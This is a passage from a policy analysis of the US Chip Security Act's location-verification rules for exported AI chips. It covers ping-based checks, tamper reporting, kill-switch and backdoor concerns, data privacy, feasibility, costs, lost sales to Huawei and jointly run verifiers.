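- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server, which the bill calls "ping-based"
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

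The bill uses "attestations" to mean statements from companies, not reports from chips. Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so it could implement the Act entirely through audits and company statements, without any chip sending a report. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States, and they would presumably cover a chip already installed abroad only if its owner re-exported or transferred it.

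Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the bill for being too slow. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the comparison of the March text with the original is easy to extend to June:

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a mechanism | After 180 days | After 1 year | After 1 year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2 years |
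| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| Rules on reporting diversion or tampering | Due after 180 days | Mandatory, due after 1 year | Optional, due after 1 year |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until four years after enactment, if at all. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, Huizenga said it had benefited from "industry feedback", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, but he didn't link that feedback to the deadlines.

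The last row matters most for tamper detection. The March text required Commerce to make companies tell BIS, its export-control office, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. This included cases with evidence of tampering, such as attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism. The June text says only that the final rule "may include" such a duty.

If Commerce did impose it, a missed check-in could be enough to trigger a report, because the chip's status would be unconfirmed. But companies would first get "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. If Commerce allowed 30 days, an operator could take a chip away for a ten-hour attack and return it the next day without having to report anything.

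The Act does not rule out disabling chips. One clause provides that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofenced chip stops working outside a permitted area.) The clause does not forbid Commerce from requiring them, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, overstates this by claiming that the clause "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Commerce must also study ways to prevent "unauthorized use", which could include a license that stops a chip from working. A court might still read the kill-switch clause as a limit on what Commerce can do.

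### Hidden access and remote shutdown

In the summer of 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about its chips' security. Transformer suggests that the American tracking proposals had added to the regulator's concerns. Nvidia responded that its products have no backdoors, which are hidden ways around normal security controls, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to the Taipei Times (2025). When it announced its fleet software in December, Nvidia added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking or kill switches either.

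Opponents of backdoors argue that anyone who finds one can use it, whatever its designer intended. Foreign buyers also have some reason to fear that tracking would lead to remote shutdown. In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. The original Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to slow or stop chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out. Foster's planned licensing bill would revive the idea.

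Some critics compare the Act to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s that let law enforcement read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check can't read anyone's data and needs only a software update. Clipper relied on stored copies of secret keys, whereas a verifier needs only each chip's public key, so someone who broke into the verifier could not use those keys to impersonate a chip. The comparison fits a licensing scheme better, because the license issuer holds a secret key that every licensed chip depends on.

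Supporters mainly reply that a chip can send reports without giving anyone a way to disable the chip. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Reporting software could fit that description, but a hostile operator who controls the software can switch the reports off.

The penalty for missed check-ins could be imposed outside the chip. The operator could stop reporting at any time and the chip would keep working, but the manufacturer would then refuse to sell the operator more chips, or an inspector would visit. This seems compatible with everything Nvidia has said against backdoors and kill switches. These penalties would have little effect on an operator who needs no more chips and won't admit inspectors.

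Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could also in principle sign a firmware update that disables a chip that today only reports. Operators can refuse to install an update, but a verifier that sets a minimum firmware version would penalize them for refusing. Letting customers' experts examine new firmware before it became compulsory would reduce this worry, though Nvidia would have to show them code it currently keeps secret.

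Open-source agents offer only limited reassurance. A customer can build the agent from its published code and so be sure of what it does on the host, but cannot use that code to check the GPU's closed firmware, let alone its tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the Chinese regulator cannot confirm it by reading the agent's code.

### New vulnerabilities

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected to the original bill because of the technical risks of a reporting channel. Even without a deliberate backdoor, new code can contain mistakes. If a law put the same reporting code on every exported chip, one mistake could affect all of them.

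The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would extend the attestation functions that chips already have, and so would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. That claim doesn't cover mistakes in the added software, which might let an attacker forge reports or, at worst, take control of the processor that runs the code. But the addition could be small, because the chip only has to accept a random number of fixed length and return a signature. This is much easier to test than a program that accepts many kinds of commands.

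The June text of Huizenga's amendment requires less security analysis for the mechanisms that companies would have to adopt soonest. When Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms two years after enactment, it must examine whether they would create vulnerabilities and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. For the first set, it must consult security experts but doesn't have to do the same analysis. Commerce could fix this by doing the full analysis before issuing its first rule.

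*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, raises a different security problem. It notes that the bill did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised the trusted execution environment, or what would happen to operators who faked their telemetry. The cheap attacks on server processors in autumn 2025 show that such a compromise is realistic. The June text makes any violation of the Act an export-control violation, but it still leaves the Commerce Department to work out how to verify location after a compromise.

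### Exposure of commercial data

A cloud company might not want a competitor, or the US government, to know how many chips it has and who uses them. Supporters reply that location checks reveal much less than the data companies already collect. The CAIS Action Fund notes that Nvidia promotes detailed monitoring of power and temperature, which can reveal when a customer is training a model, whereas a location check would show a chip's location only to within about 50 miles.

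The comparison is fair in terms of the amount of data. However, customers choose commercial monitoring and can limit what it sends, and they may object more to a government receiving the data than to a supplier receiving it. The 50-mile figure is also optimistic for remote checks. It corresponds to a round trip of about 0.8 milliseconds, including processing and any detours, so a landmark server would have to be very close to each data center. Most checks would probably locate a chip less precisely, which is good for privacy but may make them less useful near borders.

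The CAIS Action Fund also argues that data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. The June text doesn't guarantee this, because it allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and to require designers, sellers, distributors and others to supply the information. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. A foreign cloud company could reasonably object to the record because it would show how much computing power each company had.

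Collecting less data would address privacy objections better than promising to keep the data private. Commerce could store each chip's country instead of its exact site, and delete old results after a fixed period. The end-user record would remain sensitive because its purpose is to connect chips to companies.

### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" on-chip mechanisms. Its chief executive, John Neuffer, used the phrase in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). Transformer reports that several trade associations had told Congress in July 2025 that the technology needed a comprehensive feasibility review before any legislation. They also pointed out that many data centers have no outside connection.

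Neuffer's statement came three weeks before the committee approved its amended text, which allows on-site audits. It is hard to call these audits infeasible, and they also address the objection about isolated data centers, though only by giving up remote reporting there.

Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded during technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the bill, so his memory of an informal remark is weak evidence by itself. Infobae reports that he also said he hadn't asked why Nvidia did not adopt tracking voluntarily.

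The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and cites working prototypes on the H100. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available. Nvidia's November announcement that overseas neoclouds must use its fleet software is consistent with these assessments. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the announcement as part of a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter export controls.

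Much of the dispute comes from using "feasible" for three different achievements:

- **Building a location check.** The prototypes leave little doubt that engineers can do this on recent chips.
- **Running it worldwide without too many false alarms.** Nobody has published results that would settle this. Nvidia's fleet service is large, but it may not time the chips' replies.
- **Resisting an operator who cheats.** This is much harder, and success on a cooperative site says little about it.

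The industry's demand for testing at global scale is partly circular because, as the CAIS Action Fund complains, the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. Commerce could address this with a staged trial, since the June text lets it vary the requirements by region and company. The trial would need many sites, not just many chips, because chips at one site share a network and tend to fail together. If none of 20 sites had a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 sites had one, the upper limit would be about 1%.

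The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software and firmware checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. That argument holds if each chip has its own key and stealing a key takes hours, but not if operators can fake the location in unsigned telemetry, because one script could then do it for thousands of chips.

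### Cost

Neuffer called the proposed features "costly", but published estimates are low. IAPS estimated that a purely software-based scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reported later IAPS estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers.

The servers alone would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, well above the earlier total, presumably because the estimates assume networks of different sizes. Using existing cloud servers, as an H100 demonstration did, could lower the cost. Even the highest figure is small next to the value of the hardware. Spread over a million exported chips, it comes to $12.50 per chip per year, while the 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 were worth roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each, according to estimates the CAIS Action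 Fund cites.

Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review's account, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that ping-based checks were the cheapest of the Act's options. Infobae gives no cost figures, but the ranking is plausible because every on-site audit requires staff and travel. Avellar and Grunewald also describe delay-based checks as relatively cheap, and say remote video inspections take fewer resources than physical ones.

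Too many false alarms could make a scheme expensive even if its servers and firmware cost almost nothing. Suppose one chip in 1,000 fails its check for an innocent reason each year, and each investigation costs $5,000. For a million chips, the investigations would cost $5 million a year, as much as 200 landmark servers. Honest operators would also have to pay staff to answer questions and keep records.

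Nvidia also disputes that the problem is large enough to justify the expense. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, Transformer reports. The federal smuggling charges of March 2026 make that claim hard to defend, and by October 2026 the company had softened its position. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that authorities and the media had found an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had. This later claim is at least arguable, though investigators probably find only some of the cases that occur.

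### Lost sales and Huawei

The most serious commercial objection is that foreign customers will buy from other suppliers. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of US control. If customers switched to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, the United States would lose the sales and the ability to check the chips. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind American companies in quality and scale.

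China accounts for little of what Nvidia could lose. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Eastland, although sales of less advanced chips to the region brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. Most of the sales at risk are in countries that can legally buy advanced American chips but might choose not to.

Supporters argue that tracking would increase chip sales abroad. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) contains a finding that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to international partners. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* makes a similar case for "trusted trade" and argues that location tools can protect privacy. Some supporters have a commercial interest in the bill. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security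 Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass it, and GeoComply is a location-verification company.

Which side is right depends on what tracking is compared with. Tracking can only discourage buyers if exports would otherwise be unrestricted, but it could help them if the alternative is a license requirement or a ban. In July, Nvidia warned that restrictions on exports to Southeast Asia, which have since been imposed, could have "a material impact on our business", The Standard reports. A buyer in Malaysia may now be better off with a monitored chip than with a long wait for permission. The sales executive at Nvidia's partner in Malaysia reasoned the same way.

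But the June text does not guarantee looser controls in exchange for monitoring. Commerce would only have to tell Congress whether it recommends looser controls for chips with security mechanisms, so a country could accept monitoring and still face the same license requirements. The argument would be much stronger if Commerce committed in advance to faster approval for buyers whose chips passed their checks.

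The text includes a safeguard for American competitiveness. Commerce must assess foreign rivals every year and may waive the Act's requirements, but only if the mechanisms unduly burden American companies and conflict with national security, and its other export powers have failed to deal with the competing foreign chips. Commerce must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Those conditions would be hard to meet quickly, so the waiver would probably come after American companies had lost a good deal of business.

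### China and the countries that host American chips

Beijing's public objections go beyond security. In July 2026, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest" and called on the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes the statement as a response to three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Better software can't resolve this objection, because the checks are meant to enforce controls that Beijing rejects.

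Countries allowed to buy the chips may want to stop smuggling through their territory, because it can lead the United States to tighten restrictions on everyone there. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud in a case said to involve chips going to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Transformer. But these countries may object to a foreign agency holding records on their companies or sending inspectors to their data centers.

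The June text partly addresses this by requiring Commerce's proposed regulations to explain how the rules apply in countries with data-privacy laws or laws that require companies to keep certain data inside the country (data-localization laws). A host country could, for instance, let a local verifier keep the detailed records and send Commerce only a list of failed checks. The text provides for "flexibility" for such laws but doesn't define it, so companies in these countries can't yet know whether they could obey both governments.

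### Jointly run verifiers

A host government might object less if it helped run the verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that investing in verification now could make future agreements easier by reducing their costs and security concerns. For exported chips, the seller's government, the host's government and an independent body could each run a verifier. If a finding of tampering required two of the three verifiers to agree, neither government could fabricate or suppress one alone.

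Joint control could also protect the end-user records. The verifiers could encrypt each owner's name and split the key so that any two of the three could open the record, but none could do so alone. A small example shows how this works. Let the key be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Someone picks a random number, say 5, and gives verifier *x* the share

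share(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 11).

The three verifiers get the shares 1, 6 and 0. Any two shares determine the straight line they lie on, and the line's value at *x* = 0 is the key. One share alone reveals nothing about the key because it fits every possible key equally well. Real keys are much larger, but the method is the same. If a chip vanished, two of the verifiers could agree to find out who owned it without revealing the other owners' names.

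The Act seems to allow this arrangement, because Commerce can accept any mechanism that shows with significant confidence that chips have not been diverted. Commerce might be reluctant, though, because a finding that needed a second vote would take longer, and the department would be sharing information about suspected smugglers with governments that might warn them. Commerce would also have to agree not to use its power to keep its own list of locations and end users, since that list would defeat the purpose of sealing the records.

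All three verifiers would still depend on Nvidia's reference values, so they would accept altered firmware if the US government secretly ordered Nvidia to approve it. Publishing every reference value in a permanent public log would stop Nvidia from showing different values to different verifiers, but someone would still have to examine the firmware to learn what the approved version does. China's cyberspace regulator would therefore still have its doubts about an American chip, even if Chinese officials sat on a verifier's board.

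The checks would also remain one-sided, because the Act exempts chips in the United States. A country that wants to buy the chips may accept monitoring of its data centers even though their American competitors avoid it. But rival states making an agreement would probably each insist on checking the other's data centers, and American operators would then have to decide how much of their own activity to reveal.
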